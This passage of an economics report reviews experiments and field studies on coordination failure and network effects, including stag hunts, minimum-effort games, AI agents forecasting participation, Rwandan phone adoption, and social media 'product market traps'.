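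To predict choices, they used the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag still does at least as well as hare. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter needs a chance of at least 3/4 that the other will join in, so the basin is 1/4. Stag is risk dominant when its basin is larger than 1/2. Risk dominance shows only whether the basin exceeds that threshold, while the basin's size measures how much a player can doubt the partner before hare becomes the better choice.

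By the eighth round, most people chose stag in the two versions of the game where it was risk dominant. Where stag's basin of attraction was between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 90%, and in several sessions everybody chose it although it was not risk dominant. Overall, people chose stag more often when its basin was larger. But nearly three quarters of the versions had a basin between 1/5 and 1/3, so the pooled data provided little evidence about other values.

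The new experiment covered a wider range of games. Seventy students played 16 stag hunts at once on the same screen for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, players got 90 points each if both hunted stag and 60 each if both hunted hare. The games differed only in the payoffs when one player hunted stag and the other hunted hare. The table shows seven of the 16 games.

| Stag hunter's payoff when the partner hunts hare | Hare hunter's payoff when the partner hunts stag | Basin of stag | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
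|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |
| 20 | 25 | 0.62 | 73% | 91% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 20 | 65 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 85 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |

In the last round, a majority chose stag in seven of the eight games where it was risk dominant and in none of the other eight. Risk dominance predicted the majority's choice quite well in these games, but not the size of the majority. Stag is risk dominant in both the second and the fourth row, yet 91% chose it in one game and 40% in the other. The two games differ only in a payoff that nobody receives at either equilibrium. Choices also varied between groups playing the same game. In the third row, more than 90% of one session came to choose stag, but fewer than 20% of another did.

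When players fail to match each other's choices, they can do worse than at the worst equilibrium. In all of these games, the payoff when both players hunt stag is 1.5 times the payoff when both hunt hare, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. In the fourth row, 40% of players chose stag by the end. If players are paired at random, both hunt stag in 16% of pairs, both hunt hare in 36%, and the two choose differently in 48%. The average payoff is then 51.6, less than the 60 they would get if everyone hunted hare, and the optimum is 1.74 times that average.

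Dal Bó and colleagues also ruled out risk aversion as an explanation. Another 70 students played for points that counted as chances of winning a fixed prize, which removes the usual reason to avoid risk, and they chose much as the first group did. When students played only the game in the fifth row, stag became common, although only 20% chose it when the same game was one of 16 played at once. Adding three more options to the single game hardly changed this, so the number of options does not seem to explain the difference. But in the first round, students chose stag more often in a game if the games next to it on the screen had large basins.

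*When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), describes one with an even more favourable result. Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight play 75 stag hunts in which the payoffs and the labels of the choices kept changing. By the last ten rounds, about 90% of choices were efficient, even when hare was risk dominant. The experimenters argued that people who cannot rely on experience with one fixed game look for a general principle, and that "choose what is best for both" is an obvious one. The effect of a larger basin is therefore more likely to hold in a new setting than any particular percentage is.

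### When the lowest or the middle choice decides

Larger groups did much worse in an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

The payoffs in this game depend on the lowest effort anyone chooses, not on how many players choose the same effort. But the game resembles one in which a strategy succeeds only if every player chooses it, because a high effort is worth choosing only if nobody chooses a lower one. It is an equilibrium for all players to choose the same effort, whatever that effort is. Each player gets $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, so the price of anarchy is 1.86.

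The groups had 14 to 16 members and played ten rounds. In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) reports that 31% of players chose 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1, but that players moved towards 1 in later rounds. Devetag and Ortmann list several replications of this collapse, with groups as small as six.

Two people who played together repeatedly coordinated on an effort of 7, but when experimenters formed new pairs each round, efforts changed slowly and with little or no trend.

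Group size matters because of the payoffs. A player who raises her effort by one level pays 10 cents, and she earns 20 cents if this raises the lowest effort in the group. She should do it only if the chance that everybody else chooses at least that effort is above 1/2. With one partner, she needs to be just over 50% sure of that person, but with 14 others who choose independently, she needs to be about 95% sure of each one.

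Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, then let the middle choice decide. In groups of nine, each person received

0.60 + 0.10 × (median effort) − 0.05 × (own effort − median effort)².

Each player again earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. This time choices neither collapsed nor improved. All six groups ended at their own first-round median, which was always below 7.

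Crawford explains both results with one model, in which players adjust towards the last announced number but differ in unpredictable ways. Suppose a group's average choice is 5 and its lowest is 2. If everybody moves halfway towards the lowest, the average falls to 3.5. As long as players still differ, someone is again below the average, and the average falls further. In the median game, high and low choices roughly balance around the middle one, so moving towards it hardly changes the average. Crawford estimates from the data that the differences between players shrink to zero with experience, so each group stays at the level it has reached by then.

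Theories that leave out this drift predicted less well. Crawford compared Harsanyi and Selten's theory with first-round choices in five versions of these games. The theory predicted the most common choice in three versions when it gave priority to payoff dominance, and in two when it didn't.

Joint moves are also harder in the minimum game than in the median game. If nine people all choose 4 in the median game, five of them can switch to 7 together and get $1.30 each instead of $1.00. In the minimum game, a group whose members all choose 1 can earn more only if every member switches.

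### A game with a critical mass

Devetag (2003), in *Coordination and Information in Critical Mass Games*, used payoffs that do depend on counts. In each of 14 rounds, seven people each picked a number from 1 to 7. Anyone who picked i earned f_i(k) = i points if the number of people who picked it, k, was at least i, and 0 otherwise. Picking 1 therefore always earned 1 point, while picking 7 earned points only if all seven people picked it.

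The only equilibria are the seven outcomes in which everyone chooses the same number. When players split and enough of them choose the highest number in use, a player on a lower number gains by joining them. If too few choose it, they get nothing and would do better switching to 1, which guarantees a point. Welfare is 49 when everyone chooses 7 but 7 when everyone chooses 1, so the price of anarchy is 7.

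In a second version, once enough players chose a number to reach its threshold, each additional player who chose it added a point to the payoff of everyone who had chosen it. Players then earned 13 points each if everyone chose 7 and 7 points each if everyone chose 1, which lowers the price of anarchy to 1.86. Devetag also varied what players learned after each round.

| Payoff above the threshold | What players saw after each round | Groups that reached all-7 |
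|---|---|---|
| Constant | Everyone's choice | 7 of 12 |
| Rising with each extra person | Everyone's choice | 9 of 12 |
| Constant | The middle choice and their own payoff | 0 of 5 |
| Constant | Only their own payoff | 0 of 5 |

Players who saw only the middle choice used it to match one another and mostly settled on 3 or 4. Those who saw only their own payoff never reached any equilibrium. No group in any version settled on the safe number 1, although van Huyck and colleagues' large groups had fallen to the lowest effort in the minimum game. Four people who agree on 4 in the critical-mass game get their 4 points whatever the other three do, whereas one person choosing 1 in the minimum game lowers everybody's payoff.

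Why the second version did better is less clear. In its first round, 41% of players chose 7, compared with 23% in the first version with the same information, but Devetag found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of first choices. The exchange rate between points and euros also differed. Players could therefore have succeeded faster because of the growing benefit itself or because it changed how attractive the numbers were relative to each other.

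### Leaving a worse equilibrium

Some of these groups reached an inefficient equilibrium and then left it. In one, the most common choice was 3 for six rounds and then gradually rose. All seven members chose 5 in round nine and 7 two rounds later. Two more groups moved from everyone choosing 6 to everyone choosing 7. But others reached 4 or 5 and were still there at the end.

In the version with constant payoffs, seven people who all choose the same number i can improve only if at least i + 1 of them move together. They could not talk, so someone had to move first and accept a loss. A player who leaves all-5 for 7 gives up 5 points that round and gains 2 in every later round if the others follow at once. The player therefore comes out ahead only if all-7 then lasts at least three rounds. Someone who is already earning nothing gives up less by moving. In the successful groups of this version,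 players who had just earned nothing chose 7 in 40% of cases, compared with 22% for those who had earned something.

A player's choice can act as a signal only if others see it. In *Overcoming coordination failure in a critical mass game*, players could pay a fee to reveal their choices to their group. Half the groups escaped coordination failure when the fee was low, and none did when it was high. Simulated players who learned from past play reproduced which groups escaped only if they were also farsighted, inclined to take risks or concerned for others.

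*The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested directly for lock-in, which economists often illustrate with the QWERTY keyboard layout, citing it as an inferior standard that won by coming first. Participants chose between a better and a worse platform, and the worse one sometimes had a head start. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty such competitions. If lock-in had a 5% chance in each competition and the competitions were independent, sixty competitions without lock-in would occur only about 5% of the time, so lock-in must have been rare in this setting.

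Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found the same tendency when platforms differed mainly in quality. Markets tipped to the more efficient platform even where theory allowed both to survive. Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), summed up the first study by saying that the market always goes to the superior platform.

The almost perfect tipping to the better platform found in earlier work does not hold in general. Heggedal and Helland (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, first reproduced it, including in the case where the worse platform starts with a monopoly. It disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs that players get when they are not at an equilibrium, even though the change did not affect which equilibrium was payoff dominant or risk dominant, or how much a player could be sure of getting. Dal Bó and colleagues' students reacted similarly when the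 payoff to a lone hare hunter rose from 25 to 45. One possible reason is that higher payoffs in a divided market make it less urgent to agree.

Many groups kept a norm after it had become harmful in another large experiment, by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021). Participants' preferences shifted gradually away from the established norm, but anyone who abandoned it faced a penalty for not conforming. A model with a tipping threshold correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Harmful norms persisted even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high.

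A small calculation shows how much that cost matters. Suppose people meet at random, the new norm is worth b more to each person than the old one, and a mismatch costs each of the two people c. If a share x has already switched, someone who stays with the old norm expects to lose cx. Someone who switches expects b − c(1 − x). Switching is better when

x > (1 − b/c)/2.

With b = 1 and c = 2, the threshold is 25% of the population, and the first person to switch gets −1. With c = 10, the threshold is 45% and the first person gets −9. The benefit of switching is the same in both cases, but in the second almost half the population would have to switch at a loss.

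The experiments also differed in what players knew. In the platform experiments, one platform was better from the start. In the norm experiment, preferences changed over time, and a person who would gain from a new norm still had to guess whether enough others felt the same. Most groups abandoned the harmful norm when the experimenters helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits. The two sets of results are therefore consistent. People tend to leave a bad equilibrium if the first to move lose little and everyone can see that the alternative is better, and they tend to stay if early movers lose a lot or cannot tell who would follow.

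A group may keep making the same choice because of its members' temperament rather than its history. Al-Ubaydli points out that very cautious people may choose the safe option in every round, and would return to it even after a better start. Individuals seem to differ in lasting ways. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who choose stag in a stag hunt are also more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. To isolate the effect of history, experimenters have to impose it on otherwise similar groups, for example by giving one platform a head start.

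Groups that have coordinated efficiently can also return to low effort. Between two runs of the minimum game, Van Huyck and colleagues had some groups play rounds in which effort above the minimum cost nothing. These groups quickly reached the efficient outcome, but fell back to low effort when the cost returned.

### AI agents as players

Liu and colleagues, whose six-scholar conference is the running example in this report, also ran the game with 50 AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5, with standalone values from 0 to 49. Each agent was told the price of taking part and the strength β of the network effect, either 0.25 or 0.75 per participant, and then forecast how many of the 50 would participate. Each strength was tested in one condition without history and twelve with it, which combined four price orders with three memory lengths, for a total of 26 conditions.

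Each price in the experiment had only one equilibrium because, as with the six scholars, standalone values differ too much, relative to the value of having company, for a second to exist. The experiment therefore did not test whether agents choose a good equilibrium over a bad one. The six prices at each strength gave equilibria with 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 participants, and the agents had to find these numbers.

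Without history, they forecast too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. Part of this pattern is unavoidable because the right answer is 50 at the lowest price and 0 at the highest, so any error at these prices must be towards the middle.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error, a kind of average miss that gives large misses more weight. Without history, the error was 6.7 participants at the weaker network effect and 14.0 at the stronger one. An agent that ignored the price and always answered 25 would have an error of 17.1, only slightly worse than the forecasts at the stronger effect.

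The equilibrium is also harder to find when the network effect is strong. If the price rises by 1, the equilibrium number of participants falls by 1/(1 − β), which is 1.3 at the weaker strength and 4 at the stronger. A shared mistake also reduces participation more. If all the agents expect ten participants too few and act on that expectation, actual participation falls short by about 2.5 at the weaker strength and 7.5 at the stronger.

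Access to earlier rounds helped most when prices moved steadily in one direction.

| Order of prices | Weak effect, shortest memory | Weak effect, longest memory | Strong effect, shortest memory | Strong effect, longest memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging, by less each time | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging, by more each time | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

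With the shortest memory, errors were often larger than with no history. Agents may have relied too much on the last number they saw. When prices rise or fall steadily, the equilibrium changes by ten participants a round, so repeating the last number is a tolerable guess. In the sequence where the swings become smaller, the equilibrium jumps from 0 to 50, then to 10 and then to 40, so the last number is a very poor guess.

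These forecast errors reduce welfare only if they change an agent's decision. At the price where 30 agents should participate, an agent who expects 20 to participate decides wrongly only if it is close to indifferent. That is true of three of the 50 agents at the weaker strength and eight at the stronger.

A wrong forecast can raise welfare. In *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) ran the conference game with six agents based on Alibaba's Qwen models. With β = 0.75 and a price of 5.99, only scholar 6 attends at equilibrium, for a total payoff of 0.01. The agents still expected about four participants after seeing earlier rounds, which the researchers call "AI optimism". Equilibrium attendance is too low in this game, so optimism corrects part of the shortfall. If all six acted on a forecast of four, scholars 3 to 6 would attend. Scholar 3 would lose 0.74,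 but the total payoff would rise to 3.04.

Liu and colleagues contrast their 50 agents with the rational players of economic theory, who ignore past outcomes. But past outcomes also seem to influence real people, since van Huyck and colleagues' groups stayed at the median of their first round. Neither experiment with AI agents included human participants. GPT-5 and these Qwen models are also well behind the systems available at the end of 2026, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

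### Stakes, group size and repetition

The sums in these experiments are small. In the minimum game, the best and worst equilibria differ by 60 cents per person per round, and someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 earns 60 cents less than if they had also chosen 1. Students in Dal Bó and colleagues' main experiments earned about $34 on average. Small stakes need not matter if costs and benefits shrink in the same proportion. But a mistake in the laboratory lasts one round, while a household or firm that buys into the wrong network may be stuck with it for years. Experiments with low-stakes, reversible choices therefore probably make leaving a bad equilibrium look easier than it is.

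Most of the groups had between two and 16 members. In a group of seven, everybody can notice that one person has switched to 7, and others may follow. In a market with thousands of buyers, hardly anyone would notice. Large markets can still coordinate, since a service may need only a modest share of users to be worthwhile. But results from small groups with full information are weak evidence about markets in which buyers see only a total, or nothing.

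Repetition gives players time to learn, but it also gives them a reason to sacrifice something now to influence later rounds, and the two effects are hard to separate. A person who buys a telephone once has time to learn but no such reason to sacrifice. Few experiments ran long enough to test predictions about the long run. If they occasionally made mistakes, the ten players in the last section would eventually leave the joint option, but a 14-round experiment would almost never show it.

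Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They have good evidence for the laboratory, where small groups, visible choices, low costs of experimenting and talking beforehand all help players coordinate. Their case for the world outside is weaker. They argue that real situations usually offer more chances to talk and to observe others than the early experiments did, but they also note that experimenters have rarely matched their payoffs to those in a real market. How often people fail to coordinate in such a market depends on how much users gain from one another and what it costs them to switch, and both amounts have to come from data on that market.

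## Estimating the loss in real markets

In a real market, unlike in a laboratory, an analyst must infer the payoffs from what people do, which is hard for two reasons. First, friends may adopt the same product because each finds it more useful when the other has it, or because they have similar tastes. Second, a market is in only one state at a time, so the better equilibrium, if one exists, has usually not occurred.

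### Why adoption figures are not enough

Suppose a phone company covers one village well and another village of the same size badly. In the first, 60% of people buy a phone, and in the second 20% do. Everyone's friends live in their own village, and nobody cares whether their friends have phones. Across the two villages, a person whose friend has a phone still has a 50% chance of owning one, compared with 33% for a person whose friend has none. An analyst who didn't know about the coverage could mistake this gap for a network effect. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called the general difficulty the reflection problem. When a person and her group behave alike, it is hard to tell whether she is following the group or they are all responding to something they share.

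The mistake can change the estimated loss completely. In the telephone-style service, 80% of people subscribe at a price of 0.16, and the loss compared with connecting everybody is 0.084 per head. Suppose instead that the service is worth 0.8v to each person, however many others subscribe. The person who is just willing to pay 0.16 still has v = 0.2, so 80% still subscribe, but there is no loss because nobody's choice affects anybody else. Observing how the share responds to price would not distinguish the two cases, since any falling demand curve could come from some distribution of standalone values.

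Separating the two explanations requires a change in other people's adoption while a person's own price stays the same. Suppose a charity gives free lines to half the population, chosen at random. If the service is worth vz, the share who subscribe among those who still have to pay rises from 80% to 82.5%, because the network has grown. If it is worth 0.8v, the share stays at 80%. The difference is small because the network was already large, so a study would need a large sample to detect it.

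Chance or policy can sometimes have the same effect as the charity. A hill may block the signal to some of a person's friends, or a government may subsidise phones in some districts and not in others. In 2008 Catherine Tucker estimated network effects in a video-messaging system from a change in how useful the system was for another purpose.

Such evidence shows how people respond to a few more adopters, but that is not enough to value an outcome far from the present one. To value such an outcome, researchers can estimate each person's payoffs and simulate what everyone would do under other conditions. They can also offer people money to give up a product, first alone and then together with the people around them.

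### Mobile phones in Rwanda

Björkegren (2013, *The Adoption of Network Goods*) used 5.3 billion records from Rwanda's main mobile operator, covering January 2005 to May 2009, to estimate payoffs. The operator had more than 88% of the market and Rwanda had very few landlines, so the records cover nearly all remote conversations.

A subscriber who pays for a minute's talk with a friend must think it worth at least its price. Björkegren first estimated how much more it was worth from how talk time changed with prices and signal coverage. With full coverage and the lowest prices in the data, the typical link between two people cost the caller about 4 cents a month and gave her a net benefit of 7 cents. The median subscriber had 61 links, so these small sums added up.

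This avoids much of the problem caused by friends being similar. Similar people may well buy phones in the same month, but their similarity does not make them pay to call each other. The method assumes that the people a subscriber eventually called are the ones she wanted to call all along.

The dates on which people bought phones provide a second estimate of the network's value. The cheapest common handset fell from about $70 in 2005 to $20 in 2009, while the number of people one could call kept growing. Anyone who bought early paid more for the handset in return for extra months of calls. Similarity between friends could again bias the estimate, so Björkegren used changes in coverage that depended on Rwanda's hills, and changes in contacts' adoption that came from a government subsidy. The resulting estimate was consistent with the one he inferred from calls.

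To simulate a different policy, he starts with a list of the months in which people joined. Each person picks the best month given everyone else's, and the computer repeats this until nobody wants to change. The telephone-style service reached its equilibrium by the same kind of adjustment, but here over a million people each care about their own contacts. One run takes about 12 hours.

The simulation's result depends on its starting point, as it did in the simpler service. Starting from the two extremes, everybody joining at once and everybody waiting, would bound the whole set of equilibria. Björkegren starts from the dates when people actually joined, which probably leads to the equilibrium nearest to the one that occurred. The records also leave out everybody who had not joined by May 2009, which was most of the population. His simulations can therefore estimate what a particular policy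 changed, but not how far Rwanda was from the best possible network.

One such policy was the 2008 subsidy, under which the government bought 53,352 handsets, about 8% of the number then in the country, and distributed them at low prices through 15 of the 30 districts. The handsets were all one model, otherwise rare in Rwanda, so Björkegren and Karaca (*The Effect of Network Adoption Subsidies*, 2020) could identify 41,225 accounts that received one. The recipients evidently had a use for the phones, since they made about 38 calls a month, the same as people who had bought phones at full price around that time.

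The draft of *Network adoption subsidies* (Bjorkegren and Karaca, 2022) compared simulations with and without the subsidy programme and attributed 73–76% of the additional revenue to people who had received nothing. The published version lowers this to at most 69%. For each extra dollar the operator earned from recipients, it may therefore have earned up to $2.20 from others, who called the recipients or bought phones sooner because of them.

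That is good evidence of a large external effect, but it measures revenue rather than welfare. An operator that expects this revenue has a reason to subsidise handsets itself. That reason is stronger for an operator with most of the market, which would keep most of the revenue, than for a small competitor, because much of the benefit would go to its rivals' customers. The loss from too little adoption therefore depends both on who owns the network and on how much its users gain from one another. Björkegren and Karaca found that the subsidy raised welfare, so the operator had not already captured every worthwhile gain.

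### A payment app in Costa Rica

Costa Rica's central bank developed SINPE Móvil, an app that lets people send each other money by phone. In *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) combine its transaction records with administrative records, which they use to reconstruct each user's network. They estimate that an additional adopter in a person's network makes the app considerably more useful to that person, and they separate this effect from similarity between people in the same network.

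Network data are especially valuable here because the app's sudden growth could have occurred without any network effect, as in the two villages. According to Araujo, the app started in 2015 but spread rapidly only from 2020. The pandemic gave everyone a reason to avoid cash at the same time.

In the model that Alvarez and colleagues fit to these data, adoption can settle at several levels, including zero. If too few people adopt at the start, it can stay at zero. Even when the app succeeds, adoption grows gradually, because people in the model look ahead and can benefit from waiting until others have joined. In the calibrated model, the best subsidy leads to universal adoption, so any lower level of adoption involves a loss.

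By Araujo's figures, more than 80% of Costa Ricans over 15 were active users by 2025, so the remaining shortfall may matter less than the slow start. If the telephone-style service had almost no users for five years before reaching 80%, the loss would be 0.34 per head in each of those years, or 1.7 in total. Having 80% connected instead of everybody loses 0.084 per head a year, so that shortfall would take about twenty years to add up to the same amount. Neither the price of anarchy nor the price of stability includes the loss from delay.

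### Putting a price on TikTok and Instagram

In Rwanda and Costa Rica, the concern was that too few people would join. A popular product can also have too many users, if each new user makes non-users worse off.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Each student answered a series of questions about whether they would close their account for a given sum, until the researchers had narrowed the price to a range of $20. A computer would then draw an offer at random. If the offer was at least a selected student's price, the student would get the full offer and leave the platform. If it was lower, the student would keep the account and receive nothing. Students had no reason to exaggerate their price, because doing so would not increase the payment and could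 only lose them a deal they wanted.

The students put a price on leaving the platform in three situations. In the first, a student would leave alone. In the second, a student would leave when the researchers had also offered money to all the other participating students at their university. In the third, one student chosen at random would decide whether all the participants, including that student, left together. The others would get just enough money to make up for leaving, so the student deciding did not need to worry about them. Students could also offer to pay for everyone to leave in this third situation. If the student who decided went back to the platform early, the shutdown would end for everybody.

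The table gives the averages from Bursztyn and colleagues' published appendix. Positive amounts are what users wanted to be paid, and negative amounts are what they would have paid. The researchers included map apps for comparison, since people presumably mind less if others use maps without them.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Leaving when others have been offered money to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
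| Everyone taking part leaves together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% | 26% |

The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, because TikTok is less useful when fewer fellow students are on it. The fall to −$24 has a different cause. Economists usually measure a product's value to a user by how much she would need to be paid to give it up while everybody else keeps using it. If being left out is unpleasant enough, she will demand a high price even if the product has made her life worse.

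If the average TikTok user's welfare is set at zero when nobody on campus uses the platform, it is −$24 when everybody does. If she alone left, it would fall to −$79, because she would need to be paid $55 to leave, so she stays. The usual measure takes −$79 as its zero point and therefore gives a benefit of $55. This could not happen in the original telephone game, where staying out always paid 0.

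Students who did not use the platforms gave more direct evidence of the harm. On average, they would have paid $65 for a TikTok shutdown and $39 for an Instagram shutdown, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. The researchers also asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction. But a student who only wanted help to quit could have got it by leaving alone for a small payment, so addiction does not easily explain why students valued leaving alone and leaving together differently.

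Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma. About 70% of users still wanted to be paid to leave after the researchers had made the offer to everyone else, so many might want to come back if all the students left together. Then an empty platform would not be an equilibrium, and even the best equilibrium would be worse for many users than having no platform. The experiment does not establish this, because students valued a platform that only some of their friends had left.

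### How far to trust these figures

The spread of answers in the appendix implies a standard error of about $5 for the TikTok average and $7 for the Instagram average. TikTok's −$24 is therefore clearly below zero, but Instagram's −$6 could easily be zero or slightly positive. There is no doubt, however, that the gap between leaving alone and everybody leaving is large for both platforms.

Being left out may not explain all of that gap. Even for map apps, the average was $32 lower when everybody left than when the student left alone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students dislike large technology companies, digital products or other people's phone use. They point out that the average for maps was still positive when everybody left, so their questions do not automatically produce negative answers. But if the same dislikes, or something in the wording, also lowered the social media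 figures by $32, the averages without that effect would be about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram. Harm to non-users would still make the usual measure too high, but it would no longer make the averages negative.

The range of possible answers also differed. Students could state a negative value only for the joint shutdown, since anyone who wants to leave alone can do so for free. To check whether this mattered, the researchers assigned −$210 to everyone who would have left alone without payment. The average price of leaving alone was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, so the different ranges cannot explain the result.

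Another objection is that the participants may not be representative. They were students, about 70% of them women, and only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join a study that might require them to leave the platform. People who value a platform highly were probably more likely to refuse. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that this limits what they can say about students in general. But they also put an unpaid question to Instagram users who had refused, and 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) defend the use of students on the grounds that they are heavy users and matter for policy, and add that similar harm probably exists in other groups even if its size differs. Those are good reasons to study students, but the claim about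 other groups is a guess until somebody repeats the experiment with older adults or teenagers.

The mass shutdown never took place because it required the researchers to recruit two thirds of the students at a university, which they did not manage anywhere. Their recruitment panel included about 7% of undergraduates at the universities concerned. Students in the Instagram study nevertheless put the chance of success at 45% on average, so most of them probably thought their answers might count. Those who put the chance above the median gave an average value of −$19, and the rest gave an average of $4. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that doubt about the shutdown made their estimate too cautious. Another possible explanation is that students who wanted a shutdown were more inclined to expect one.

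Even if it had gone ahead, the shutdown would have covered only one campus. The students estimated that fellow students made up 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram, so they could still have missed out on what other friends were doing. The researchers therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on the harm, which is reasonable if the harm grows with the number of people who remain on the platform.

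The four-week limit is a more serious problem. Two thirds of the TikTok users said they would rather live in a world with TikTok, yet these same people would have paid an average of $15 for the campus to go without it for a month. Many of them may have wanted a shared break from TikTok, not its abolition. More TikTok users than Instagram users would pay for a four-week shutdown (60% against 46%), but fewer would prefer a world without their platform (33% against 57%). Multiplying a monthly figure by twelve is therefore a risky way to estimate the annual loss from social media.

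A later experiment used a possible government ban instead of a shutdown organised by the researchers. In the weeks before the United States banned TikTok in January 2025, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 how much they would need to be paid to give up another app, both if TikTok was banned and if they alone stopped using it. On average, participants put the chance of a ban at 46%, close to the 42% on a betting market. The share who valued Instagram more under a ban exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points. For YouTube, the difference was 16 points. This confirms that people distinguish between leaving alone and leaving together when a shutdown is a real possibility. It does not show that they would welcome a ban, because the researchers measured the value of the other apps and not of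 TikTok itself.

Similar harm may be common elsewhere. In *Non-User Externalities*, Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) report survey evidence of it in many of the 25 product markets they studied. They distinguish it from pollution because people who suffer from being left out can escape by joining, whereas victims of pollution cannot escape by polluting too. Each person who joins, however, increases the pressure on those who remain outside.

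### The keyboard dispute

Lock-in to an inferior standard is harder to measure, because the comparison is with a product that hardly anyone uses. The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that its success was an accident of timing. Its designers had arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Offices then bought machines that typists could already use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the time August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s, QWERTY was too well established to displace. As evidence that the rival was better, David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, according to which an employer would recover the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

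In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence. In the Navy's report, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved from 32 to 56 words a minute after about 83 hours of practice, while 18 who had further training on QWERTY improved only from 29 to 37. But Liebowitz and Margolis found no sign that the Navy had assigned typists to the two groups at random, and the report calculated the two groups' progress differently. Dvorak was also serving in the Navy as an efficiency expert and may have been involved in the tests.

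They also described a 1956 study by Earle Strong for the US government. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than a matched group who continued to train on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have questioned Strong's impartiality too, and his sample was very small. Still, his results make a ten-day payback hard to believe.

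Liebowitz and Margolis added that QWERTY had beaten many rival keyboards in the 1880s and 1890s, when manufacturers competed in public typing contests. This weakens the idea that QWERTY won merely by coming first, but it is little evidence of how QWERTY compares with Dvorak's layout, which did not yet exist.

A worse standard is not enough to prove an inefficient lock-in. Suppose a typist would save g hours a year with the new layout if everybody used it, has T years of typing ahead of her, and would spend c hours on retraining. If she switches alone, she also loses m hours a year because most machines still have the old layout. Everybody switching is worthwhile if gT is greater than c, and nobody switches alone if (g − m)T is less than c. An inefficient lock-in therefore requires

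(g − m)T < c < gT.

If c is above gT, keeping the old layout is efficient, even though a society starting afresh would choose the new one. If c is below (g − m)T, a typist gains by switching even if no one else does, so the old layout should not last.

Suppose retraining takes 100 hours, roughly as Strong found, and the new layout makes typing 5% faster, which is more than his results suggest. Someone who types for 1,000 hours a year would save about 48 hours a year and make up the retraining time in just over two years. Over ten years she would save 476 hours, or 376 after subtracting retraining, so a switch by everybody would be worthwhile. She would also gain by switching alone, unless using a different layout from everyone else lost her more than 38 hours a year. A typist who moved between offices in 1950 might have lost that much. Today people can change the layout on their own computers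 in seconds, yet few do. Either the advantage is smaller than 5%, or people do not know about it, or they dislike retraining more than the hours alone would explain.

The dispute has mostly been about g and c, and neither side measured m. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that a large employer could retrain its own typists and buy its own machines, which would make m small. If the Navy's figures had been right, such employers would have been passing up an easy profit. A defender of David could answer that retrained typists might leave for other jobs, or might refuse to learn a layout that no other employer used. Settling this would require evidence on how often typists changed jobs and how hard it was for them to switch between layouts.

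The most useful evidence on typing speed would come from a study that randomly assigned beginners to the two keyboard layouts, trained them equally and followed them for several years. Beginners have no old habits to unlearn, so retraining would not obscure the comparison. Because c is close to zero for each new generation, even a small advantage would make the new layout worth teaching if everyone changed. No such study settled the question in time for either side to use it.

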